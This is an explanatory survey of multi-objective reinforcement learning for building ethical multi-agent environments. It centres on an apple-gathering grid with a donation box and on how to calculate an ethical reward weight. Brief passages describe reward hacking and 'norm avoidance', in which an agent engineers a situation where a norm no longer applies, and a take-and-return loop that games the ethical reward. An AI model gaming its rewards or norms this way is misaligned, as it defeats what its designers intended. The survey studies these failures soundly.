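# Designing ethical multi-agent environments with multi-objective reinforcement learning, and what ethical behaviour costs in task performance

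## Agents that learn from more than one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent several rewards, one for each thing its designers care about. Some researchers use it for ethics, giving the agent one reward for doing its own task and another for respecting a moral value, such as helping those in need. The problem becomes harder when several agents share an environment, because what one agent can achieve depends on what the others do.

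Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, put two agents on a small grid where apples grow. Each agent needs ten apples to survive, and when both step onto the same apple, the better gatherer gets it. When the researchers rewarded the agents only for gathering, the weaker one ended with too few apples to survive in 60 per cent of the test runs. This happened because every extra apple raised the better gatherer's reward, even after it had enough to live on, and no part of that reward depended on whether the other agent survived.

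Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed the published work and found that research teams rarely use the same test settings. The only kind of test they found being used much was the fair sharing of resources among several agents.

### One agent, then several

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in steps. Each step starts from a state, which in the apple grid is where the agents stand, which cells hold apples and how many apples each agent has. The agent takes an action, such as moving left, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or randomised, with a probability for each action.

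Training looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set it to 0.8, so an apple worth 1 now counts for 0.8 if it comes one step later and about 0.11 if it comes ten steps later. Most environments involve chance (in this one, apples regrow at random), so agents are trained to raise the average, or expected, return.

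The agents used Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods. It keeps a table that estimates the return from taking each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken a little way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate for the new state.

In a Markov game, several agents act at once. Their actions together determine the next state, often with some chance involved, and each agent receives its own reward. If every agent but one holds its policy fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem, called a Markov decision process. While all of them are still learning, each agent's problem keeps changing, and "the best policy" no longer has a clear meaning. Game theory offers several substitutes for it.

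Suppose there are two patches, a rich one with three apples and a poor one with one. Each agent picks a patch, and if both pick the same one, the strong agent takes all the apples there. The table lists the strong agent's apples first.

| | Weak agent goes to the rich patch | Weak agent goes to the poor patch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent goes to the rich patch | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong agent goes to the poor patch | 1, 3 | 1, 0 |

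A best response is the policy that gets an agent the most reward given what the others do. If the strong agent goes to the rich patch, the weak agent's best response is to go to the poor patch, where it gets one apple instead of none. If the strong agent goes to the poor patch, the weak agent's best response is to go to the rich one. A dominant policy is one that is best for an agent whatever the others do. Going to the rich patch is dominant for the strong agent, because it gets three apples there whatever the weak agent does.

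A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy (one policy for each agent) from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. This table has one, with the strong agent at the rich patch and the weak agent at the poor patch. An equilibrium only has to be stable in this sense, so this one remains an equilibrium even if the weak agent needs two apples to live and therefore starves.

The same definitions apply in a full Markov game, where the entries of such a table would be the returns of whole policies and would be far too numerous to write out. Dominance also matters for learning, because the strong agent can discover its dominant policy without a model of the weak agent, while the weak agent has to learn against an opponent whose behaviour may still be changing. When every agent follows a dominant policy, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, but many games, including this one, have a Nash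 equilibrium even though not every agent has a dominant policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore aim for the stronger property, an environment in which ethical behaviour is each agent's dominant policy.

### Choosing between pairs of returns

In a multi-objective Markov game, each agent receives a list of rewards at every step instead of a single reward. Here each agent receives two. R0 measures its individual objective, which is its own task, and Re measures the ethical objective, which is the moral value the designer wants it to respect. A policy therefore has two returns, one for each objective.

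A designer could instead write one combined reward from the start, and most engineers do. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the usual process, in which engineers guess at some penalties, train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this search is half-blind and leaves a moral or political judgement to whoever tunes the numbers. A combined reward also hides the reasons for a decision. In their example, a robot smashes a vase, and an engineer trying to find out why it did not swerve learns only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate rewards, the engineer could see that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by half a percentage point, and could then debate whether that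 was a good reason.

Keeping the rewards separate means that some policies cannot be ranked against each other, because each has the higher return on one objective. The returns therefore give only a partial ordering, and choosing a policy requires a further rule. The table lists five policies available to the strong gatherer while the other agent's policy stays fixed. Its last three columns add the two returns after multiplying the ethical one by the ethical weight, w.

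| Outcome | What the agent does | Task return | Ethical return | Total, w = 0.2 | Total, w = 0.6 | Total, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps every apple | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Gives away some surplus | 8 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | Gives slightly more, inefficiently | 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 4 | Gives away all its surplus | 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 5 | Gives the same, and wastes time | 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

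One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Outcome 4 dominates outcome 5, since the agent helps just as much and gathers more. The remaining four outcomes make up the Pareto front, where any gain on one objective means a loss on the other. Pareto dominance rules out wasteful outcomes but little else. For example, outcome 1, in which the agent gives nothing, is on the front along with outcome 4.

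The commonest rule for choosing is the weighted sum, the simplest kind of scalarisation (turning a list of rewards or returns into one number). With w below 0.4, outcome 1 has the highest total. Between 0.4 and 0.8 outcome 2 wins, and above 0.8 outcome 4 does. The outcomes that win for some choice of positive weights form the convex hull, here 1, 2 and 4. (In geometry a convex hull runs all the way round a set of points. In this literature the term covers only the part of the edge that faces higher returns.)

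Outcome 3 is on the Pareto front, but no value of w makes it the best choice, because it beats outcome 2 only when w is above 2 and outcome 4 only when w is below 0.5. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives a case where somebody might want such an outcome. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site to satisfy two kinds of client, even though there may be no pair of prices at which it yields the most money.

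Instead of weighting the objectives, a lexicographic ordering ranks policies by ethical return and uses task return only to break ties. Outcomes 4 and 5 both score 10 on the ethical objective, and outcome 4 ranks higher because it scores better on the task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy best-ethical if it has the highest task return among the policies with the highest ethical return. Under this ordering, no gain on the task can make up for even a small ethical loss, so a sixth policy that scored 10.1 on ethics and 0 on the task would rank first.

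In the example, a weight above 0.8 and the strict priority both select outcome 4, for a reason that applies generally. A policy with the highest possible ethical return also maximises the weighted sum that gives the task no weight, so it lies on the outer edge, where weighted sums can reach it. The task still needs some weight, because without it outcomes 4 and 5 tie and the agent could choose the wasteful one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that strictly positive weights always select Pareto-optimal policies, a guarantee that fails if a weight can be zero.

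Weighted sums are also popular because they work with ordinary single-reward algorithms such as Q-learning. Weighting the two rewards at each step and then adding up over time gives the same total as adding up each reward first and weighting at the end. A designer can therefore give the agent the single reward R0 + w·Re at every step, and the existing convergence proofs for these algorithms still apply.

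Other rules do not have this property. Suppose an agent's score is the smaller of its two reward totals, and it must choose between an action that gives rewards of (4, 4) and one that gives (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3) so far, (4, 4) is better, because its totals become (7, 7) rather than (3, 8). If it has collected (5, 0), (0, 5) is better, because its totals become (5, 5) rather than (9, 4). Roijers and colleagues use this case to show that the right action can depend on the agent's whole history of rewards, which a standard learning algorithm does not track.

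The gap at outcome 3 closes if the agent may mix policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between the policies behind outcomes 2 and 4 averages a task return of 6 and an ethical return of 7.5, which dominates outcome 3. Qiu and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some positive weighted sum if policies may be randomised. They also show that some Pareto-optimal policies may not be best for any such sum if policies must be deterministic. For agents that minimise long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the best policy under any strictly increasing scalarisation is a mixture of deterministic policies, with no more policies in the mixture than there are objectives.

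This does not depend on chance. Roijers and colleagues describe an environment with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the (1, 1) action is Pareto-optimal among policies that repeat a single action, though it is not optimal for any weighted sum of the two rewards. But a policy that alternates between the other two actions dominates it whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.5.

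Mixing has ethical drawbacks. Roijers and colleagues point out that tossing a coin over a patient's treatment may be inappropriate even if the average outcome is good. An agent that helps on average may still fail somebody on a particular run. Weights also give poor control over mixtures. At exactly w = 0.8, outcomes 2 and 4 both total 12, and so does every mixture of them, so no weight singles out the half-and-half mixture. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues recommend a different scalarisation, which takes the weighted shortfall from the best achievable value on each objective and minimises the largest of these.

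The discussion so far has held the other agent's policy fixed. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) study what happens when that policy changes too. Their example is a pair of traffic lights at neighbouring junctions, each of which balances the number of cars it lets through against fairness between its queues. Cars that leave one junction join the queues at the other, so whether a light can let more cars through without becoming less fair depends on its neighbour's timing. A designer therefore cannot work out each agent's Pareto front separately.

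Lin and colleagues propose the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent, acting alone, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that every finite multi-objective Markov game has one in randomised policies, and that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the single-reward games formed by summing each agent's rewards with some set of strictly positive weights, so ordinary methods for such games can find them. Such an equilibrium need not be ethical, however. Two agents that each keep every apple they can reach may well be in one, so a designer who wants the weak one to survive has to give the ethical objective priority over the task.

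### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can encourage ethical behaviour by changing either the environment or the agents. In the environment, the designer can change the rewards so that an agent with any competent learning algorithm gets the most reward by behaving ethically. Alternatively, the designer can keep the task and ethical rewards separate and give each agent an algorithm that handles both, for instance one that follows a lexicographic ordering. In the review by Vishwanath and colleagues, changing the reward function was by far the most common choice, with 22 papers against eight that changed the policy directly.

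Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue for changing the environment rather than the learning algorithm, for two reasons. Agents learn more easily from one reward than from two, and a designer often can't control which algorithm other people's agents run. A plan that relied on the algorithm would fail if an agent's owner chose one that ignores Re or ranks it last. This second argument is good for an open system with many owners, but much weaker for a company that trains its whole fleet and can choose the algorithm as freely as the rewards. It also holds only if the designer can change the rewards other people's agents receive, which will not always be true.

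In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue against merging several moral considerations into one number. They say it hides trade-offs, makes behaviour sensitive to the scale of each reward and encourages agents to exploit the gap between the number and what it stands for. They also wonder whether reinforcement learning can avoid such merging. Hidden trade-offs are less of a concern when the designer keeps R0 and Re separate until the last step and calculates the weight from them, because whoever has to decide can then see the trade-offs. However, this does not correct an Re that measures the wrong thing.

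The environment-design work began with a single agent. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar separated writing a moral value as rewards from combining those rewards with the task's. They also proved that a large enough ethical weight always exists if ethical behaviour is possible. They extended the method to several agents in 2023. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extended the single-agent version to several moral values at once.

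## Writing a moral value as a reward

To make the apple grid a test of beneficence, the moral value of helping others, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added a donation box. Either agent can put an apple in or take one out, so the better gatherer can pass on its surplus. The ethical reward gives it a reason to do so, and has two parts:

Re = RN + RE

The normative reward, RN, is negative when an agent breaks a moral requirement and zero otherwise. The evaluative reward, RE, is positive when the agent does something praiseworthy and zero otherwise. The table gives the values for the apple grid, where an agent needs ten apples to survive.

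| Act | Situation | RN | RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take from the box | Agent has fewer than ten apples | 0 | 0 |
| Take from the box | Agent has ten or more | −1 | 0 |
| Donate an apple | Agent has more than ten and the box has room | 0 | +0.7 |
| Donate an apple | Agent has ten or fewer, or the box is full | 0 | 0 |
| Move or stand still | Any | 0 | 0 |

The agent loses 1 from its task reward for each apple it gives away. The penalty for taking too much applies even if the box is empty, because the researchers treat the attempt as wrong in itself.

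### Duty, and what goes beyond it

Moral philosophers long sorted acts into those a person must do, those a person must not do, and those that are neither good nor bad. In 1958 J. O. Urmson argued that this leaves out good acts that nobody has a duty to perform, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. A list of rules can't capture them, because a rule requiring the sacrifice would make everyone who holds back a wrongdoer, while a rule merely permitting it would treat it as neither good nor bad. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore use two scales, one for an agent's duties and one for what it deserves praise for.

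In the single-agent version of their method, the designer writes the moral value as a set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an act, and gives each act worth judging a score between −1 and 1. Prohibited acts must have negative scores, and obligatory acts must have scores of zero or more. RN falls by 1 for every norm the agent breaks, whether by doing a prohibited act or by omitting an obligatory one. RE equals the act's score if that is positive, and is zero otherwise.

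In the paper's example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can carry the rubbish to a bin, which takes longer, or throw it aside, which may hit another agent. The task reward is 20 at the destination and −1 for each step spent anywhere else. Hitting the other agent gives an RN of −1, and using the bin gives an RE of +1. With RN alone, the agent could satisfy the ethical objective by throwing the rubbish where nobody is standing, so RE is needed to make using the bin part of ethical behaviour.

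The two-part reward is also meant to stop an agent from making up for wrongs with good deeds. A policy counts as ethical only if it has the highest possible return on both parts. But the agent trains on their sum, so a good deed can offset a wrong. The researchers prove that the policies with the highest sum are exactly the ethical ones if at least one policy reaches both maxima. Suppose the highest possible normative return is 0 and the highest evaluative return is 5. If some policy achieves both, its total is 5, and only another policy that achieves both can match it. If the agent must instead choose between normative and evaluative returns of (0, 2) and (−1, 5), the policy with the violation has the higher sum, 4 against 2.

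The apple grid doesn't quite meet this condition. When the box is full, an agent with ten apples can take one out, for a reward of −1, and put it back, for +0.7. It gets the highest evaluative return by doing this forever and the highest normative return by never doing it. With a discount factor of 0.8, each round changes its ethical return by −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44, so the agent does best by leaving the box alone.

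Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that any other positive reward for donating, such as 2.34, would have led to the same ethical behaviour, because their method adjusts the ethical weight to the scale of the rewards. This is wrong under the grid's rules. At 2.34, each round of taking an apple and giving it back is worth −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = +0.87, so an agent that maximised Re would keep doing this even when the box was full. The reward for donating has to stay below 1.25 to prevent this. Changing the ethical weight wouldn't help, since it multiplies both parts of Re alike. Their theorem about rescaling doesn't apply here because it assumes that one policy maximises both parts, and no policy in this grid does.

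### Two conditions on the ethical reward

The version for several agents also requires equal treatment, which means that every agent gets the same ethical reward for the same act. In the apple grid, both gatherers lose 1 for taking from the box when they have enough, and both gain 0.7 for donating a surplus. Rewarding only the better gatherer for donating would break this condition. The burden can still be unequal, because the better gatherer reaches ten apples sooner and so will usually be the first to give. A designer who thinks the better-off owe more can still write this into Re, as long as the state records who is better off.

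The other condition is that no act may earn both a reward and a penalty in the same state, which excludes acts that are good in one way and bad in another. The same act can still be judged differently in different states. For example, taking an apple from the box is wrong for an agent with twelve apples and acceptable for one with six.

Such acts are common. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) uses a stock example from moral philosophy, in which someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner comes across a drowning child. If the designer has written promise-keeping as an obligation and rescue as praiseworthy, saving the child earns both a penalty and a reward. To satisfy the condition, the designer would have to cancel one of them, presumably the penalty. This gives the right verdict but loses some information. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that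 the broken promise still matters, since it explains why the rescuer owes the friend an apology.

### What the format can express

In this format, a prohibition is a penalty on an act, and an obligation is a penalty on every alternative to the required act. A recommendation is a positive reward, and a permission is a reward of zero. Because the rewards depend on the state, a designer can also write exceptions, such as allowing agents in need to take from the box.

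The reward omits some moral distinctions. An act that is blameworthy but permitted scores zero, the same as an innocent one. The researchers chose this to avoid restricting the agent further, but it makes throwing rubbish onto an empty pavement score the same as walking along it. The single-agent method also gives every broken norm a penalty of 1, however serious it is, although the definition for several agents allows penalties of any size.

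The ethical reward also depends only on the state and the agent's own act, so it doesn't measure whether anybody benefits. An agent in the apple grid earns 0.7 for a donation even if nobody needs it, but nothing for leaving apples on the ground for the weaker gatherer, which might help just as much. A later section covers a separate approach, in which rewards depend directly on how other agents fare.

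Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately exclude moral dilemmas by assuming that the norms never contradict one another. They defend this with a claim from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that, in a true dilemma, there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that picks the wrong one does no more harm than a person would. This may be fair for true dilemmas, but most conflicts between values are milder and have better and worse answers. The 2026 extension by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deals with these conflicts by ranking the values. In its example of a self-driving car, the car's behaviour changes with the order of safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement stands for the car's own task.

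### Other sources of ethical rewards

In the apple grid, the researchers stipulated a penalty of 1 for greed and a reward of 0.7 for a donation, and they present these numbers as an illustration. Other groups have looked for ways to derive an ethical reward instead of stipulating it.

A moral reward can come from a set of artificial judges. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes AJAR, a framework that he developed with Rémy Chaput and other colleagues. Judging agents, which are separate from the learning agent, use formal argumentation to decide whether its latest behaviour respected a given moral value. In formal argumentation, a program lists arguments and records which ones attack which. An argument stands if other arguments defeat all its attackers. The judges take in the agent's conduct, its circumstances and the arguments for and against,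 and they return a verdict, which the framework turns into a number and combines with the task reward.

Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, applies the same idea to norms from several stakeholders, who may disagree. Suppose a norm forbids a taxi from speeding. A passenger's medical emergency might be an argument for setting the norm aside, and ice on the road an argument for restoring it. The system uses the stakeholders' norms, these arguments and the facts of the current state to determine whether each norm applies and whether the agent has broken it. Writing all the arguments by hand would be slow, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts them, and the attacks between them, from data.

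Exceptions to a norm give agents a new way to cheat. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designers intended. An agent may, for instance, bring about a situation in which the norm no longer applies. In the apple grid, an agent with ten apples could give one away, leaving it with nine, and then take one from the box without penalty. It would only end up with ten apples again, but a similar trick might benefit the agent in a more complex environment.

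Other researchers try to learn values from people. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of value names for a particular setting, comparisons showing which of two courses of action is preferable, and demonstrations of how different agents behave. From these, their method produces a reward function for each value, which they call its grounding, and a set of weights for each agent, which describes how much each value matters to that agent. They tested it on a firefighting simulation and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

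These learned weights describe the trade-offs that people make, whereas a designer calculates the ethical weight described in the last section so that the moral value always takes priority. The learned weights are also hard to determine, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. The road network adds another difficulty because its values are correlated. If the fastest route is also the safest, a driver who takes it reveals little about which of the two mattered.

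Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that learning from behaviour aligns an agent with human habits, which may not be ethical. Learning from behaviour is also a poor method for norms that allow no exceptions. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never steal it, however often people do. Explicit norms are safer in such cases, provided that somebody can write them correctly.

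None of these methods determines whose values count. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that values vary between people, depend on context and change over time. Even people who hold the same value can apply it in opposite ways. In their example, one person defends a polluting factory because it brings the community jobs, and another opposes it because the pollution harms the same community. They conclude that deciding how to combine people's values is a moral and political problem that optimisation can't settle. The equal-treatment condition holds every agent to the same Re even if their owners disagree about what it should contain. A designer can revise Re when opinions change, but must then recalculate the weight and retrain the agents.

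### Errors in the specification

The mathematical guarantees take the ethical reward, Re, as given and do not establish that it is right. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that they assume Re already contains all the necessary ethical knowledge. If it doesn't, the agents will learn the wrong behaviour as reliably as they would have learned the intended behaviour.

Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", an early example of writing a moral value as a reward, by David Abel and colleagues. An agent can bake a cake for three people, kill them, or first ask a companion which of these is ethical. Baking is right and earns 1 in one possible world, while killing is right and earns 3 in the other. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so its best policy is to ask and then do as it is told. Abel and colleagues took this as evidence that reinforcement learning can find the sensible policy.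 Knoks and Slavkovik reply that because the reward defines what is moral in the example, killing three people is the morally best act in the second world.

Giving ethics priority over the task makes errors in the ethical reward Re more dangerous, because the agent will give up any amount of task return for a worthless gain in Re. This is a reason to check what the best-ethical policy does before deploying it, but not to abandon the method, because putting the task first would be no safer when Re is correct.

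### Acting for moral reasons

Even if Re is correct and the agent maximises it, some philosophers would hesitate to call its behaviour moral. Knoks and Slavkovik draw on metanormative theory, which studies the structure that morality shares with other kinds of norms, such as prudence. Philosophers in this field distinguish a right act from a fitting response. Somebody who donates to Doctors Without Borders to look good does the right thing for the wrong reason. The strong gatherer donates because donating has the highest estimated return, and nothing in its table of estimates represents the other agent's need.

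This hardly matters to a designer who wants the weak agent to survive, as long as the apples arrive. It matters more when the situation changes or when somebody asks the agent to justify itself. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) proposes an agent that derives its duties from explicit reasons. The example is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It could knock anyone standing on the bridge into the river, and other people may already be drowning. The robot has rules such as "if somebody is in the water, rescue them", and an order of priority for when it can't satisfy them all.

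The robot learns these rules from a moral judge, which might be a group of stakeholders. If the robot passes a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds the rule. The robot therefore derives a set of obligations, instead of a reward, from corrections to particular decisions. Separate components then make it comply. A filter can block actions that would push somebody off the bridge, while the robot uses ordinary reinforcement learning to learn how to carry out a rescue.

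Dargasz built a prototype and compared it with an agent trained in an ethical environment of the kind Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues design. She judged the reason-based agent's results promising but found limitations, and she discusses the worry that such an agent neglects consequences and their probabilities. The agent's conduct also depends on the quality of the judge's corrections. She suggests that a robot that pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably reasoning soundly, but many people would disagree. Explicit rules make such a disagreement visible, but a bad judge can still teach the agent bad rules, just as a bad designer can give it bad rewards.

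Dargasz also argues that ethics by reward leans towards consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of acts make them right or wrong. This seems only partly true of the two-part reward, because RN penalises acts rather than their results. But the agent still adds up the penalties. If it must break a norm either once now or once in each of the next two steps, it compares −1 with −(0.8 + 0.64) = −1.44 and breaks the norm now. Many defenders of duty ethics would say that a person must not do wrong even to avoid doing more wrong later. The problem disappears if the agent has a policy that never breaks a norm. The method requires such a policy, but real environments may not allow one.

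### Whether morality fits into numbers

Knoks and Slavkovik also object to representing moral value as a number. An act is either forbidden or not, but rewards come in degrees, so a penalty of −1 can represent how bad an act is but can't by itself represent that it is forbidden. In the apple grid, the prohibition reappears only in the policy as a whole, since a best-ethical policy never incurs the penalty. They also argue that moral reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, which can't always be added together. A single moral reward can represent only one respect in which an act is good.

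Knoks and Slavkovik regard the work with several values as a clear improvement for this reason. They also prefer a separate moral reward to a blended one. In a version of Pac-Man by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, the program learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts, but the rewards it inferred mixed the moral constraint with success at the game. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that this leaves no clear standard for calling any of the program's behaviour moral. Keeping R0 and Re separate avoids this problem.

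They criticise the 2026 extension because its ranking of values never changes. Saving the child matters more than keeping the promise in the drowning case, but in another situation a promise might outweigh a small benefit to a child. They also object to treating achievement as one of the ethical values. Achievement can't come first in the ranking, but it can come above some of the other values, and the agent will then sometimes learn to put its own task ahead of a moral value. This second criticism doesn't apply to the two-reward version, because the task always comes last. The first doesn't apply either, but only because that version has a single moral value and no others to rank it against.

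### The case for virtues

Critics who favour virtue ethics reject both rules and rewards as the starting point. Virtue ethics treats morality as mainly a matter of character, and a good person as someone with stable habits such as honesty and generosity. It has had little influence on reinforcement learning so far. Vishwanath and colleagues found four papers that drew on it, compared with twelve that drew on duty ethics. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that rules written in advance break down in ambiguous or changing situations, and that an agent can obey them without acquiring any lasting disposition. They would test whether an agent still behaves well when its partners change or its incentives are reversed.

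One method Ghasemi and Crowley recommend starts from a template policy that represents a virtuous character, such as one that acts honestly with a certain probability. During training, the agent loses reward in proportion to how far its policy departs from the template. In an experiment based on the video game *Papers, Please*, a larger penalty led the agent to choose the virtuous action more often. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that this was a very simple setting with one agent, and that a good template is hard to write for a complex problem. The method also seems closer to an ethical reward than its motivation suggests, because the agent still maximises its task reward plus a weighted moral term. A bad template will mislead the agent just as a bad Re would.

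The proposed test is still useful. An agent from the apple grid would pass if it stopped learning when training ended, because its policy would then be fixed. If it kept learning after the ethical reward had stopped, each donation would bring only a loss of 1, and the agent would gradually learn through Q-learning to keep its apples.

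## How large the ethical reward must be

Each apple that the better gatherer donates lowers its task reward by 1 and raises its ethical reward by 0.7. If the designer added the two rewards without weighting them, the agent would lose 0.3 on every donation and learn to keep its apples. Donating can therefore increase the total only if the ethical reward has a weight, w, above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weight may need to be higher, because an agent can't gather during a step it spends donating.

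Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the search for such a weight the ethical embedding problem. The designer wants a weight w for which every policy that earns the most under the single reward R0 + w·Re is best-ethical. If an ethical policy tied with an unethical one, the agent might learn either. The task reward R0 can keep a weight of 1 because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest total.

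The problem is easiest with one agent. (With several, the weight has to work whatever the other agents do, which a later section covers.) Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, his doctoral thesis, gives a small example with the agent that finds rubbish in its path. If it throws the rubbish at the other agent, it arrives early, for a task reward of 10 and an ethical reward of −1. If it carries the rubbish to the bin, it arrives late, for a task reward of 5 and an ethical reward of 1. The bin is the better choice when

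5 + w > 10 − w,

which means when w is above 2.5. At w = 2 the agent would get 8 for throwing the rubbish and 7 for binning it. At w = 3 the totals are the other way round.

### Why a large enough weight exists

A real environment offers far more than two courses of action, but one weight can deal with all of them if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy exists. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* sketches a proof of this, and *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, gives it in full. The proof goes as follows.

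1. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies. The number may be enormous (five actions in each of 100 states give 5¹⁰⁰ policies), but it is finite. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic policy among its best, so it is enough to compare these.
2. Take a best-ethical policy and any unethical one. The unethical policy has a lower ethical return, by some amount d. It may have a higher task return, by some amount g.
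3. Under the combined reward, the best-ethical policy leads by w·d − g. This is positive as soon as w exceeds g/d, and it stays positive if w rises further.
4. Every unethical policy has its own threshold, g/d. Since there are finitely many of them, one threshold is the largest, and any w above it makes the best-ethical policy beat them all.
5. Only ethical policies are left. They all have the same ethical return, so w adds the same amount to each, and the one with the highest task return wins. That policy is best-ethical.

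To cover every state the agent might start from, the designer repeats the comparison for each state and takes the largest threshold.

The argument fails if the agent has infinitely many options to choose from. Suppose a driver can exceed the speed limit by any amount x between 0 and 1, which lowers the ethical return by x and raises the task return by √x. Speeding by 0.01 raises the task return by ten times as much as it lowers the ethical return, and speeding by 0.0001 raises it by a hundred times as much. No ethical weight w is high enough to make the driver keep to the limit. With w = 10, the driver does best by speeding by 0.0025, and a higher weight only shrinks that amount. Randomised policies don't cause this problem in a finite environment, even though there are infinitely many of them, because their returns are averages of the returns of deterministic policies.

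*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), by another group, states the same result for a single ethical reward that isn't split into normative and evaluative parts. Its agent learns separate estimates for the task and for norm compliance, and applies the weight when it chooses an action rather than during learning.

The theorem establishes which policy is best, but whether an agent finds it depends on how the agent learns. Rodríguez Soto limits his guarantees to tabular methods such as Q-learning, which have convergence proofs. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, has no such proof.

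### The weight as an exchange rate

The proof also gives the size of the weight. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, write it as a formula. For one starting state it amounts to this:

w > the largest value of (task return gained ÷ ethical return lost)

The comparison is between the best-ethical policy and every less ethical one. In the first section's example of a strong gatherer with five policies, the best-ethical policy is outcome 4, with a task return of 4 and an ethical return of 10. Three of the other four policies are less ethical.

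| Less ethical policy | Task return gained | Ethical return lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1: keeps every apple | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Outcome 2: gives away some surplus | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Outcome 3: gives slightly more, inefficiently | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The weight must exceed 0.8, the same threshold as before. Outcome 5 has no ratio because it is as ethical as outcome 4 but does worse on the task. Partial generosity sets the threshold because it gains more apples per unit of ethical return given up than complete selfishness does, even though complete selfishness gains the most apples overall.

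The weight w is therefore the number of units of task return that one unit of ethical return is worth to the agent. An agent with w = 0.7 would accept any lapse that gained it more than 0.7 units of task return for each unit of ethical return lost, so it would accept outcome 2, which gains 0.8.

The ethical weight must be much larger when a small ethical lapse brings a large task gain. The hypothetical sixth policy from the first section scores 10.1 on ethics and 0 on the task. It would become the best-ethical policy, but switching to outcome 4 would gain the agent 4 on the task and lose it only 0.1 on ethics. To prevent that switch, the weight would have to rise from 0.8 to more than 40. If the sixth policy scored 10.001 on ethics, the weight would have to exceed 4,000.

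An ethical lapse has little effect on expected return when its penalty is unlikely or delayed. An act that gains 1 on the task and has a one in a thousand chance of incurring a penalty of 1 lowers expected ethical return by only 0.001, so preventing it requires an ethical weight above 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty of 1 twenty steps away is worth about 0.012 now, so outweighing an immediate task gain of 1 requires a weight of about 87.

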